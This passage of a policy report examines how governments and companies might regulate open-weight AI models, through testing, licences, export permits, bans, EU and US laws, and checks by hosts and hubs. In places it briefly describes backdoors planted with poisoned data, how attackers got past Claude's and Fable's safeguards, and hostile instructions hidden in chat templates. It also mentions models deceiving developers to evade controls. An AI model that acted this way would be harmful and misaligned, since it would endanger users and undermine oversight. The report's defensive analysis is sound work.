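Several proposals would replace the voluntary scheme with compulsory tests for both open and closed models. Amodei and MacCarthy both want this for sufficiently capable models. A fuller proposal in Just Security would let developers offer a model in the United States only after it had passed tests for hacking, biological weapons and escape from human control. Testing would continue after release, and regulators could take a model off the market if a new flaw appeared, though this would not remove copies already downloaded.

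The proposals differ on who should do the testing. The Great American AI Act, a bill before Congress, would have CAISI run a network of vetted auditors. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, prefers an industry body modelled on FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers under government supervision. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has proposed a similar agency in which companies would have a significant say, according to The Straits Times. An industry body could probably hire experts more easily than a government office. But if closed-model developers dominated it, they could write tests that cost them little but burden their open-weight rivals.

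The Manhattan Institute proposes an incentive instead. Leading AI companies want protection from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against security threats and distillation. Under the institute's proposal, a company that accepted this protection would have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each one passes an independent risk evaluation. This addresses a weakness of mandatory testing, which can keep dangerous models off the market but does not ensure a supply of good ones.

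#### Delay

Open-weight models have recently trailed closed ones by roughly four to seven months, so a 30-day review would lengthen that gap by about 14 to 25%. If only American developers waited, their Chinese rivals would gain a month on each release. Cairncross objects more broadly that any regulatory regime would be obsolete within 48 hours.

Developers could reduce the harm from delay by offering a hosted version that has already passed the tests for hosted use while testers examine the weights. Most customers would hardly notice the wait. A hospital that must keep records on its own machines would notice, but it could use an older open-weight model for another month. Delay is a more serious problem if reviews run late. A law could let developers go ahead when the deadline passes, but an overworked agency would then let models be released untested.

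That could easily happen with the present agency. CAISI, recently renamed CAISSI, gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to *Crece la preocupación por la seguridad de la IA en EE. UU*, an Associated Press report in El Comercio. It had no permanent director when the report appeared in November. Congress would have to expand it considerably before making every leading developer wait for its results.

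#### Cost to small developers

A hypothetical review costing $1 million in staff time, computing and secure storage would take 0.1% of a billion-dollar budget but 10% of a $10 million one. The expense could push small companies out of open-weight development and leave users with fewer trusted developers.

A capability threshold would exempt most small companies from testing before release, because few of them train models near the frontier. Companies that fine-tune somebody else's model are harder to regulate. Regulators could not fully review every fine-tuned model on a hub with hundreds of thousands of them, but exempting them all would let a developer avoid testing by adding a dangerous ability later. A regulator could require a new review only when fine-tuning substantially improved a model's abilities in a dangerous field. The government could also pay for the tests.

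#### Secret criteria

Officials have good reason to keep some test questions secret, since developers could otherwise train their models to pass, and detailed hacking or biology tests might help attackers. This doesn't justify hiding the whole procedure, because officials can publish what counts as a failure without revealing the questions.

The August rules were too secret. Fortune reports that even companies working with open weights were unsure whether they could submit their models. Companies not invited to the August meeting did not know what the rules contained. If such a system became compulsory, a rejected developer would struggle to show that officials had made a mistake or favoured a competitor.

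Secret results create a similar problem for users. CAISI's reports on Chinese models gave buyers some of the best public evidence about hijacking and censorship, but by August Congress was asking why the agency had stopped publishing its findings. According to El Comercio, the White House has also asked CAISI to report informally to one of its offices, and critics fear that this will politicise the agency's work. Others hope that being closer to the president will bring it more money and influence.

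#### Foreign developers who refuse

Requiring Chinese companies to submit their models to an American agency would not be unusual. Just Security argues that China already imposes a comparable condition, since any developer, foreign or domestic, must satisfy the Chinese internet regulator's content rules before offering a model to the public there. A Chinese company might still decline to submit its model, or Beijing might tell its companies not to comply.

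Testers can examine an open-weight model without the developer's help once the weights are public. That is too late to prevent its release, but testers could still warn buyers, and American hosts could wait for the results before offering the model. The alternative is to treat a developer's refusal to allow testing before release as a failure and keep the model off the market. That would give foreign developers a stronger reason to cooperate, but some American users would lose access to models that might have passed.

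Just Security would ideally give testing to a neutral international agency whose results every government accepted. Chinese developers might trust it more than they trust the NSA. But agreeing on the tests could take years, while GLM-5.3 followed GLM-5.2 within about two months.

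## Model licences, government permits and bans

"Licensing" can refer to the model licences that developers write or to the permits that governments grant. NTIA's *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models*, a chapter of its 2024 report, mentions combining the two by requiring an agency to approve the developer's licence before the weights are released.

### What model licences forbid

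Two of the most common model licences, MIT and Apache 2.0, come from ordinary software. Under the MIT licence, anyone may use, change and sell the material if they keep the copyright notice and the licence text with it. Apache 2.0 adds a few duties, such as marking changed files, and gives users rights to the contributors' patents. Some developers have written their own licences that forbid certain uses.

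| Licence | Example | Main conditions | Forbidden uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT | DeepSeek-R1 | Keep the notice and licence text | None |
| Apache 2.0 | OpenAI's gpt-oss | Keep the notices and mark changed files | None |
| Meta's community licence | Llama 3 | The largest companies, with over 700 million monthly users, need Meta's permission; products must display "Built with Meta Llama 3" | A long list, including malware, fraud and illegal weapons |
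| RAIL (Responsible AI Licence) | The first public Stable Diffusion, an image generator | Bind the next user to the same restrictions | A list that includes exploiting or harming children |

The RAIL licence's terms extend its restrictions to altered versions of the model. But the licence is a text file stored with the weights, and someone who uploads an altered version can leave it out. If the download page doesn't name the original model either, anyone who downloads that version will struggle to find out which terms apply.

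A developer who wanted to sue might also lack a legal basis. It is unsettled whether copyright covers weights, since the numbers are set by a training program rather than a person. Without copyright, the developer would have to rely on contract law, and somebody who got the weights from a third party may never have agreed to a contract.

Few attempts to enforce model licences are on record. In March 2023 Meta used copyright notices to remove some links to the leaked LLaMA weights, but copies kept circulating. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army had built a military chatbot on an early Llama model. Meta said this was unauthorised and contrary to its policy, but it had no technical means of stopping the researchers. There appears to be no public case of a developer successfully suing someone for using open weights for a forbidden purpose.

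Licences have most clearly failed to prevent child abuse imagery. The RAIL licence on Stable Diffusion forbade this use, but offenders were already breaking criminal law and had little reason to worry about breaking a licence.

Licences are easier to enforce against companies with customers and bank accounts. Kimi K3's licence requires larger hosts to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot, and a host that ignored this would be easy to find and sue. A developer could use such an agreement to make hosts screen requests or keep logs. But Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, published in August 2026, points out that customers of an American provider might never see the terms it had agreed with Moonshot.

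No licence protects people from a malicious copy, because whoever plants a backdoor will ignore the terms. Meta's Llama 3 licence could even make things slightly worse by requiring anyone who distributes a model adapted from Llama to put "Llama 3" at the start of its name, which gives a stranger's altered version a trusted company's brand.

### NTIA's three options in 2024

NTIA considered three approaches to powerful open-weight models. The government could restrict the publication of weights, watch the models closely and prepare to act, or accept and perhaps promote openness.

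Restrictions might keep a dangerous biology model from people who could not build one themselves, and might slow rival states that build on American weights. But they would stop outsiders from examining models, and could drive researchers and investment abroad. If other countries kept publishing weights, the risk would remain despite American restrictions.

A size threshold can also miss harmful models. NTIA observed that people make abuse images with models well below 10 billion weights, the minimum in its definition of a powerful "dual-use" model. It cited Stable Diffusion 3, whose versions had between 800 million and 8 billion weights.

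The second option, monitoring, would give the government time to hire experts and develop tests. It would also cost a lot of public money and require companies to disclose information, which might be hardest for small ones. Promoting openness through subsidies or procurement would help small businesses and academics, but it could leave the government knowing little about the risks.

American constitutional law complicates the first option. Some commenters on the report argued that publishing weights is protected speech, since courts have protected the publication of some software code. Others disagreed, and no court had settled the question for weights.

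In July 2024, NTIA recommended that the government not restrict the publication of model weights for the time being, but collect and assess evidence and be ready to impose restrictions if the risks grew. That was reasonable when models were far less capable than K3. It also left later officials with the hardest decision of how much evidence would justify a restriction.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

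Six months later, in its last days, the Biden administration imposed a permit requirement, but only for closed models. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required companies to get a permit before sending abroad the weights of any closed model trained with at least 10^26 operations, the arithmetical steps a computer performs in training. It made exceptions for recipients based in certain allied countries.

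The same company could have published the weights on Hugging Face without asking permission, because the rule exempted published weights. It also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model, so each open release that surpassed the previous best could have freed some closed models from control.

A permit rule that exempts published weights makes more sense as protection for secrets than as protection against misuse, because publication gives the weights to everyone, including the people the permit was meant to exclude. American export law generally does not restrict published information, and a permit is pointless once anyone can download the file. No open-weight model was then known to have passed the threshold, so the exemption seemed to carry little risk.

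The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. The Commerce Department formally rescinded it in the November 2026 regulation that also restricted Chinese companies' use of overseas data centres, according to National Law Review (2026). This ended the rule's control on model weights, but developers gained little because the rule had never restricted published weights and nobody was enforcing the rest.

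Meanwhile, the government had used export controls less predictably. It suspended foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 after a "trusted partner" reported a way round Fable's safeguards. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) identifies the partner as Amazon. Anthropic replied that the bypass was simple and that other public models had similar weaknesses. When the controls ended, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable.

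In effect, Fable needed a government permit, although the executive order signed that month said it did not create a licensing requirement. The White House also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 at first to a small group of approved partners. These interventions applied to hosted models, which a government can switch off with an order to one company.

### China's Announcement 48

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries published Announcement 48, which proposes adding 40 technologies to the country's export control list. Twenty-three of them concern AI. The proposal would ban developers from exporting some of them and require a permit for the rest.

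One part, which took effect at once and applies until the new list is final, requires companies to register with the Commerce Ministry before they export any of the 40 technologies. Exports that had already begun must be registered too. Registration covers selling a technology abroad, licensing it to foreign users, and transferring control of it to a foreign owner. ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology, found no earlier revision of the list that required temporary registration. It suggests that officials want better information before they decide what to control.

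The proposed permits would cover the weights of a large model, along with its source code, architecture and training methods, if the model met any one of three tests:

- It took at least 10^26 operations to train.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters, which is another word for weights.
- It ranks in the world's top ten on a measure such as general performance, specialised ability, usage, safety or training efficiency.

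The first test uses the same threshold as the AI Diffusion Rule did. By 20 October, no released Chinese model was estimated to have reached it. According to ChinaTalk, the largest had taken about a fifth as many operations to train. Four Chinese models passed the second test, including K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max.

The third test is much vaguer. ChinaTalk notes that the draft does not specify a ranking body, and that a top-ten place in one narrow category might be enough to meet the test. A small company with an unusually efficient training method could need a permit for a model that nobody considers dangerous.

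Separate rules depend on the training data. A developer could not export a model trained on what Chinese law calls "core data", whose leak would seriously threaten national security. Exporting a model trained on less sensitive "important data" would require a permit. There are exceptions, for example if the important data is lawfully public. Foreign users couldn't easily check what a model was trained on, since developers rarely publish their training data.

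### How a successor to Kimi K3 would fare

Suppose Moonshot's next flagship has 4 trillion weights. Like many large models it uses only some of them for each token, say 100 billion, and Moonshot trains it on 50 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb multiplies the active weights by the number of tokens and then by six:

6 × 100 billion × 50 trillion = 3 × 10^25 operations

The invented model would fall well below the first test's threshold. Moonshot would have to use about 333 billion weights per token to reach it with the same amount of text. But the model's total number of weights is twice the second test's limit, so Moonshot would need a permit anyway.

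Moonshot could try to avoid the second test by building a model with 1.9 trillion weights. That model would probably still meet the third, since Uren reports that K3 came third on one index of general ability and first on a test of website programming. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) explains that a model's rank is judged at the time of export. K3 was available as a hosted model for 11 days before Moonshot published the weights, and a similar gap would give a successor enough time to appear in public rankings.

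What happens next would depend on how Moonshot offered the model. Jincheng Tongda & Neal, a Beijing law firm, analyses the main cases, and the table also includes publication of the weights.

| How foreigners get the model | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| They send requests to Moonshot's servers in China | No permit |
| They run a lightweight version on their own devices | No permit, though the ministry has not defined "lightweight" |
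| They use Moonshot's own cloud servers abroad | Permit, possibly automatic |
| They download weights that Moonshot publishes for everyone | Permit for Moonshot, which officials say would be automatic |
| A foreign company receives unpublished weights for its own servers | Ordinary permit |

Publication would therefore remain possible, and officials say they want to encourage it. According to Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, exports with automatic permits could go ahead once registered. Weights that are already public, such as K3's, would need no permit. Moonshot can't take them back, and controlling them would only stop Chinese companies from supporting a model that foreign hosts could keep selling. Anything Moonshot kept private, such as its training code, would not be exempt.

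It is unclear how routinely officials would approve permits. Colville, in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, asks whether the system will be "little more than extra paperwork" or a new means of control. Officials who grant every application at first could still refuse one later, so a developer whose business depends on publishing weights would have a strong reason to do as they ask.

Early experience suggests that registration is a formality. IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用* ("DeepSeek and MiniMax have completed registration, open-source release and overseas licensing") relays a state-media account from 22 October, six days after the announcement. Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro in early November. But state media had an interest in reporting that the system worked, and registering a release is easier than getting a permit.

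The public consultation closed on 15 November. Two days later, Global Times' *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China* (2026) defended the proposal without announcing any changes. On 1 December, *China Moves To Expand Export Controls* (2026), a notice from another law firm, Yulchon, still described the final scope as undecided. No final list appears to have been published by early December, so nobody outside the government knows whether the vague ranking test will be kept.

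### What fewer Chinese releases would mean elsewhere

The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that Alibaba said in September it planned models with 5 to 10 trillion weights. Exporting the weights of any of these models would require a permit. If Beijing began refusing permits, foreign users would keep the models they already had, but those would slowly fall behind newer ones.

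The loss would affect people who have never knowingly used a Chinese model, because many large American open-weight models are built on Chinese ones, as is Rakuten's in Japan. Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, expects Indian businesses that use DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models to face uncertainty about future releases and commercial use.

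Some of these users would probably switch to Chinese hosted services, which the draft doesn't restrict. That would be a worse option for anyone worried about malicious models, because they would send their data to the developer, couldn't scan the weights for backdoors, and could lose access at any time. An open-weight model from another trusted developer would avoid these problems, if one existed at a similar price and quality.

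Fewer releases would also have a benefit, because attackers such as those in the Cairn campaign would have to wait longer for a better model that no host can monitor. That would give defenders more time, though hospitals and small companies might lose the open-weight models they run themselves.

### Banning an app, a hosted service or a file

Governments outside China that have banned Chinese AI have mostly banned it only on their own devices. Australia, for example, ordered its agencies to remove DeepSeek's products in February 2025. That month South Korea went a little further and had DeepSeek suspend new downloads of its app over privacy concerns. People who already had the app could keep using it, the website still worked, and the weights stayed on Hugging Face. New downloads resumed about two months later.

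The Korean case shows how much depends on what exactly a government bans.

| What the government bans | What it can achieve | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| The app | Keeps the app off official phones and discourages casual users | The website, the API and the weights |
| The developer's hosted service | Stops lawful customers from sending data to the developer | Other companies' hosted versions and downloads |
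| The downloaded file | Stops hubs, hosts and businesses within the law's reach from offering or running it | Existing copies and foreign hubs |

A device ban is easy to justify because a government can decide what runs on its own phones, and officials handle sensitive information. However, it does not directly protect the public. An agency can also exclude Chinese models when it buys software, but it may struggle to find out which products contain them. Just Security reports that the programming tools Cursor and Windsurf have integrated models from Zhipu, now called Z.AI. An agency that refuses to buy Chinese models could therefore still receive code written by one.

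Just Security argues that a rushed American ban is "bound to fail", partly because nobody can recall the weights. It recommends testing the models and then using a Commerce Department programme that can bar foreign technology from American networks. There are two precedents. The department banned antivirus software from one Russian company, Kaspersky, in June 2024, and certain connected-car technology from companies under Chinese or Russian control in January 2025.

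The Kaspersky precedent fits a hosted service much better than downloaded weights. Officials acted because the program had deep access to customers' computers and Russian law could force the company to help Russian intelligence services. DeepSeek's own API raises a similar worry, since prompts go to a company that Beijing can pressure. Weights on an American server send nothing to China by themselves. Just Security accepts this but points to political bias and a tendency to write insecure code, which remain in the weights wherever they run. If tests confirm such a fault, it is a reason to ban that particular model for particular work, such as writing software for a power station.

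### What sanctions could do

Adding Chinese developers to the Entity List, as some propose, would have a limited effect on users because the list restricts what companies may export to a listed firm. Zhipu has been on the list since January 2025, but Hugging Face could still download its GLM-5.2 model and use it to investigate the break-in of July 2026.

Financial sanctions, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened in the distillation dispute, would be more disruptive because they generally forbid Americans to do business with the target. If the Treasury sanctioned Moonshot, a large American host could probably no longer sign the separate agreement that K3's licence requires. The host would then have to drop the model or break the licence, while criminals with a copy of the weights would keep using it.

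A sanctioned developer might also respond by publishing less, which would reduce the supply of models without removing any that were already out.

### Whether permits protect incumbents

Opponents of permits often argue that the leading companies want permits as a way to keep out competitors. Uren relays a claim from Axios that, a few times a year, the top laboratories or their allies press officials to ban open weights. The claim is weak evidence because it comes from one unnamed source close to the administration, but the companies do have a clear commercial motive.

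In practice, permits have not consistently favoured the leading American companies, which have so far borne much of the direct burden of American controls. The AI Diffusion Rule applied only to closed models, and the June controls took Anthropic's best products off the market. OpenAI objected to making government-approved access the normal way to release a model.

Which developers a licence or permit rule favours depends more on its design than its name. A permit required only for the largest models will spare most small developers, while one that demands lengthy proof of safety will suit companies with lawyers and big testing teams. A rule that treats hosted access more leniently than weights will favour companies that sell hosted access, whatever the rule's purpose. China's draft does this, although automatic permits would soften the effect.

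### Whether bans push users to unofficial copies

Banning a model file could plausibly send people to copies that nobody has checked. If American hubs had to delete K3, engineers who still wanted it would look on foreign sites or file-sharing networks, where an attacker could offer an altered version under the same name. Many people got LLaMA through file sharing in 2023, when Meta gave the weights only to approved researchers.

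But people who want a banned model may not need it. When Fable 5 became unavailable in June, its users could go back to another Claude model, and there is no sign that they looked for unofficial substitutes. A business with a good legal alternative will seldom risk a fine to run K3. The people most likely to seek out a banned model are hobbyists, researchers, customers who can't afford the alternatives, and criminals.

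The Kaspersky ban is a small warning that customers can end up with a product they did not choose. In September 2024, shortly before the company had to stop sending updates to Americans, its software removed itself from many customers' computers and installed UltraAV, a product from another company that few of them had heard of. Some complained that nobody had asked them. UltraAV was not malicious as far as anyone knows, but it had deep access to their computers.

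Nobody appears to have measured how a ban on an open-weight model affects unofficial copies. Researchers could count re-uploads on foreign hubs before and after a ban, and scan them for malware and altered weights. A government that bans a model could reduce the danger from altered copies by leaving the original's digital fingerprint public, so that people who download the model anyway can check whether their copy matches the original.

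## Standards for developers, hosts and model hubs

A published fingerprint helps only if people can find it and their software compares it with the file they downloaded. Provider standards could make that check routine for every model, banned or not. So far, governments have written most of their AI standards for developers, although hosts can see how customers use a model and hubs can inspect every uploaded file.

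### The EU's exemption for open-source models

The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose models. According to the European Commission's *Learn more about guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, these are models trained with more than 10^23 operations that can generate text, speech, images or video. Their developers must keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on their models, follow a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content.

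A developer that releases a model under a free and open-source licence doesn't have to prepare the documentation for regulators or other companies. The Act's drafters reasoned that open models help research, and that the published weights and architecture already give much of the transparency the documentation is meant to provide. But the weights don't show what the model was trained on, so the developer must still have a copyright policy and a training summary.

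Many open-weight models don't qualify. The weights, architecture and usage information must be public, and the developer must not make money from the model, according to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*. Charging businesses for commercial use counts as making money, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. So does collecting personal data in return for access, unless the data is used only for security. DeepSeek-R1's MIT licence imposes no such conditions. Kimi K3 probably doesn't qualify, because its licence requires large hosts to make a separate agreement with Moonshot.

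The exemption ends if a model has *systemic risk*, which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that these duties apply to open models too. Publishing a model's architecture can replace some paperwork, but it doesn't show whether the model could help someone cause harm, such as by attacking a hospital.

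The Commission's AI Office can check compliance by requesting documents or evaluating a model itself, and the Act allows fines of up to 3% of a developer's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. However, a training summary describes only broad sources of data, so nobody could use one to find the 250 poisoned documents that were enough to create a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiment.

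### Who is responsible after a modification

Under the Act, a company that changes somebody else's model can become the *provider* of the changed version, meaning the party responsible for it. The European Commission's guidelines (2025) set an indicative threshold for when this happens, which is when the changes use more than one-third of the computing used to train the original.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion weights on 5 trillion tokens. Multiplying the weights by the tokens and then by six, as for Moonshot's imaginary successor to K3, gives 3 × 10^24 operations. A company in Lyon then trains the model on another 2 trillion tokens of legal and medical text:

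One-third of the original training: 3 × 10^24 ÷ 3 = 1 × 10^24

The modification: 6 × 100 billion × 2 trillion = 1.2 × 10^24

The modification used 40% as much computing as the original training, so the Lyon company becomes a provider. Its documentation, training summary and copyright policy need to cover only what it added, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. The original developer may still have its own duties, according to Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. The two rounds of training total 4.2 × 10^24 operations, below the threshold for systemic risk. If the original model had been above that threshold, the Lyon company would have taken on all the systemic-risk duties, including notifying the Commission.

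The result would be different if the original developer had done the extra training. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that the Commission treats any further training a developer does on its own model as part of that model's lifecycle, however much computing power it uses.

If the Lyon company had used only 9 × 10^23 operations, or 30% of the computing used to train the original model, it would normally have avoided becoming a provider. But it might not know the original figure. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* explains that if a modifier can't find or estimate that figure, the limit for an ordinary model falls to a third of 10^23, or about 3.3 × 10^22. The company's 9 × 10^23 operations would be 27 times that limit. A developer that keeps its training figures secret can therefore leave its customers with duties they would otherwise have avoided.

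The guidelines aren't legally binding, and the Commission may have revised them. Mayer Brown (2026) dates guidelines on the same subject to 18 July 2026, exactly a year after the originals. That date could be a misprint, or it could refer to a new edition.

The computing power used to modify a model is a poor guide to whether the modification is malicious. An attacker who trained a backdoor into the example model with 1,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each would use about 6 × 10^17 operations, less than a millionth of the limit. The underlying legal test is whether a modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, so the Commission could perhaps pursue somebody who used little computing power to remove a model's safeguards. It would first have to find them, and computer crime laws would probably be better suited to dealing with backdoors.

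Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, takes a stricter approach in a draft statute that treats anyone who fine-tunes a model as the developer of the result. That would close the gap, but a clinic that fine-tuned a model on its house style for medical notes would also become a developer. A legislature that adopted this definition would need to limit the heavier duties to larger or more dangerous models.

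### State laws and the FRONTIER Act

American legislators have focused on developers of the largest models. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect a year later. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives in July. The table shows the bill as introduced, and California's thresholds from Counsel Stack's copy of the statute.

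| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10^26 operations | The same threshold | The same threshold |
| Where heavier duties begin | More than $500 million in annual revenue | The same revenue | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
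| Open weights | Publication counts as deployment, so the developer must publish a report on the model | Closely follows California | Publication counts as deployment, and can require a new report if the developer already hosts the model |

Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, SB 315. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office groups it with the California and New York laws as "closely related", so developers of open-weight models can probably expect similar duties there.

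The federal bill is more specific about open weights than California's law. It lists releasing weights as an example of a "substantial modification", a change in deployment that calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. A developer that hosted a model for two months and then published the weights could not rely on its original report alone. Tse and colleagues make a similar recommendation.

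The American threshold for training compute is ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. ChinaTalk's figures imply that by October 2026 the largest Chinese training run had used about 2 × 10^25 operations, which is enough to trigger the EU's extra duties but a fifth of the American threshold. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department official in charge could raise the threshold but not lower it, even if developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less compute.

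These laws are also poorly suited to malicious models. The federal bill counts a risk as catastrophic only if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause property losses above $1 billion. The incidents it requires developers to report include a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls, but not a model deceiving a customer. A coding assistant that sabotaged one bank's software could do a lot of damage without meeting either definition. And since developers can't monitor downloaded copies, they may never learn enough about an incident to trigger the 72-hour reporting deadline.

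Developers with at least $1 billion in AI spending would have to publish a safety framework and pay for an annual audit of whether they followed it. The largest, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to hire a licensed verifier to judge whether their precautions were good enough. The verifier would report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, at least every six months.

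The developer would choose and pay its verifier, which might favour lenient verifiers. The sponsors have tried to counter this by requiring verifiers to be independent of the AI industry. A verifier would also lose its licence if a model it had approved proved inadequately protected, unless it had warned the developer and recommended an adequate remedy. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that developed this approach, praised the bill but wants the government to be able to make companies fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent.

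Under the bill, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model in an emergency, either provisionally for 45 days or by a final order for 90 days at a time. The developer could demand a hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the suspension. Anthropic had no such protection when the government suspended Fable 5, but the bill's procedure would cover a similar order only if officials based it on imminent catastrophic risk.

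The FRONTIER Act's future is uncertain. It grew out of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), its drafters split it into 11 bills to get it through the relevant committees. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from adding their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan released a summary of a new version that would leave stricter state laws in force. Ten days later, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reported that the full text was still not public.

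According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Trahan may go ahead with the new version of the bill without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Democrats will control the House from January, when any bill that hasn't passed will lapse and its supporters will have to reintroduce it. The new version would also expand incident reporting. If it becomes law and stricter state rules remain in force, a developer of open-weight models might have to meet several sets of requirements for the same release.

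### What hosts can check

A host of an open-weight model can often see abuse that the model's developer cannot. Yet the FRONTIER Act would make the company that trained the model responsible for reporting incidents, and only if the model were big enough to be covered. The bill would leave states free to regulate companies that deploy models, so a state could require hosts to report incidents.

| Duty | How somebody could check it | What the check cannot show |
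|---|---|---|
| Check who the customers are | Inspect the host's records and try to open accounts with false details | Whether a genuine customer is lying about the purpose, or a thief is using the customer's key |
| Monitor for abuse | Stage attacks and see whether the host notices | How much harmful work passes as ordinary work |
| Report incidents | Compare the host's reports with its logs after a known attack | Incidents that left no sign in the logs |
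| Disclose which model is running | Compare its answers with those of the published weights | Whether the published weights contain a backdoor |

In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed that cloud companies run identity checks aimed at foreign customers. Such checks make it harder for a banned attacker to return under another name. But hosts also have to watch what customers do after they sign up. Identity checks wouldn't necessarily have stopped the criminals who used an organisation's stolen key to reach Claude, and GTG-1002 got past the model's refusals by posing as security testers.

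Monitoring reduces honest customers' privacy, because the host must read or automatically analyse some of their requests. A hospital might accept this for general questions but not for patient records. A rule could let vetted customers keep their own logs, to be opened only after an incident, but the rule would then work only if those customers noticed the incident.

Hosts also do little public testing of the models they offer. Just Security found in August that Microsoft was the only major cloud provider that had publicly claimed to have tested a particular Chinese model, DeepSeek-R1. Microsoft now says in its documentation that it has not evaluated models it doesn't sell directly, which include Chinese open-weight ones, and leaves the testing to customers. A small company that chooses a model from a well-known host's catalogue may wrongly assume that the host has tested it.

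### Whether hosts deliver the model they name

Hosts have an incentive to alter the models they run. Storing each weight in 8 bits instead of 16 halves the memory a model needs, and a customer who sees only the answers may not notice.

Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin tested for such changes in *Model Equality Testing* (2024). They sent the same prompts repeatedly to commercial hosts of Meta's Llama models and to reference copies made from Meta's published weights. They compared the two sets of answers with a statistical test, since even an unaltered model usually answers the same prompt differently each time. For 11 of the 31 combinations of model and host, the answers differed from the reference copy's by more than chance would explain.

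Compression or different software settings could also produce a mismatch, so the 11 hosts did not necessarily cheat. In August 2025 Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, gave the larger gpt-oss model the same mathematics test through several hosts. The best host scored 93.3%, Microsoft's Azure scored 80%, and CompactifAI, which sells compressed models, scored 36.7%. A Microsoft employee explained that Azure had been running older software that ignored the setting for how much the model should reason.

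A host could prevent some of this confusion by disclosing the exact model version, the fingerprint of the weights, the precision at which it stores them, and any filters it adds. Services such as OpenRouter could name the host that answered each request. Moonshot has published a tool that compares how well hosts run its earlier model, K2. The company could require hosts to pass such a test as part of its separate agreements for K3.

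Outsiders can run these comparisons only when a model's weights are public, because they need an independent copy to compare against. Testers should use prompts that look like ordinary work and keep changing them, so that a dishonest host can't recognise the tests. A host could also use specialised hardware to produce a signed record of which weights it loaded. Even a perfect match would show only that the customer was getting the named model, and its developer could still have built hidden behaviour into it.

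### Malicious files on model hubs

Measured rates of malicious files depend heavily on what researchers count. In *Models Are Codes* (2024), Zhao, Wang and colleagues monitored more than 705,000 models on hubs and found malicious code in 91, or about 0.013%. Protect AI, a security company that scans files for Hugging Face, reported in April 2025 finding unsafe or suspicious features in 51,700 models across 1.41 million repositories, or about 3.7%.

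The second rate is nearly 300 times the first, mostly because harmless models can also have suspicious features. A research model, for example, may use an unusual function that malware also uses. The security company JFrog claimed in 2025 that its scanner avoided more than 96% of the false alarms other scanners raised on Hugging Face.

Neither rate measures how likely a user is to be attacked, which the substitution argument depends on. Most models on a hub have hardly any downloads, but a malicious copy of a popular release can reach many people. The researchers also didn't compare trusted developers with unverified ones.

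Many attacks exploit *pickle*, Python's format for saving objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding what it stores, and an attacker can add an instruction that runs a program when someone opens the file. In early 2024 JFrog found about 100 models with malicious code on Hugging Face. One opened a connection that let an outsider control the user's computer. Some of the files may have been security researchers' experiments.

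Safetensors, a safer format than pickle, stores only the weights and a short description of how they are arranged, with no code to run. The security company Trail of Bits audited it in 2023 and found no serious flaw that would let a file run an attacker's code. A hub could require Safetensors for new uploads, but many older models would need conversion. *PickleBall* (2025) found that 44.9% of popular models on Hugging Face still used pickle.

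Changing the format of the weights doesn't make the rest of a repository safe. The fake Privacy Filter fetched its malware with a separate script, so safe weights would not have stopped it. An attacker could also alter a model's behaviour without running a program, for instance by putting hostile instructions in the template that arranges a user's messages before they reach the model.

Hubs can scan those files too, though attackers adapt to scanners. In February 2025 the security company ReversingLabs found two malicious models on Hugging Face that the hub's scanner had not flagged. Their makers had compressed the files in an unusual way and left them partly broken. The malicious code ran before the loading program reached the broken part.

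### How signing works

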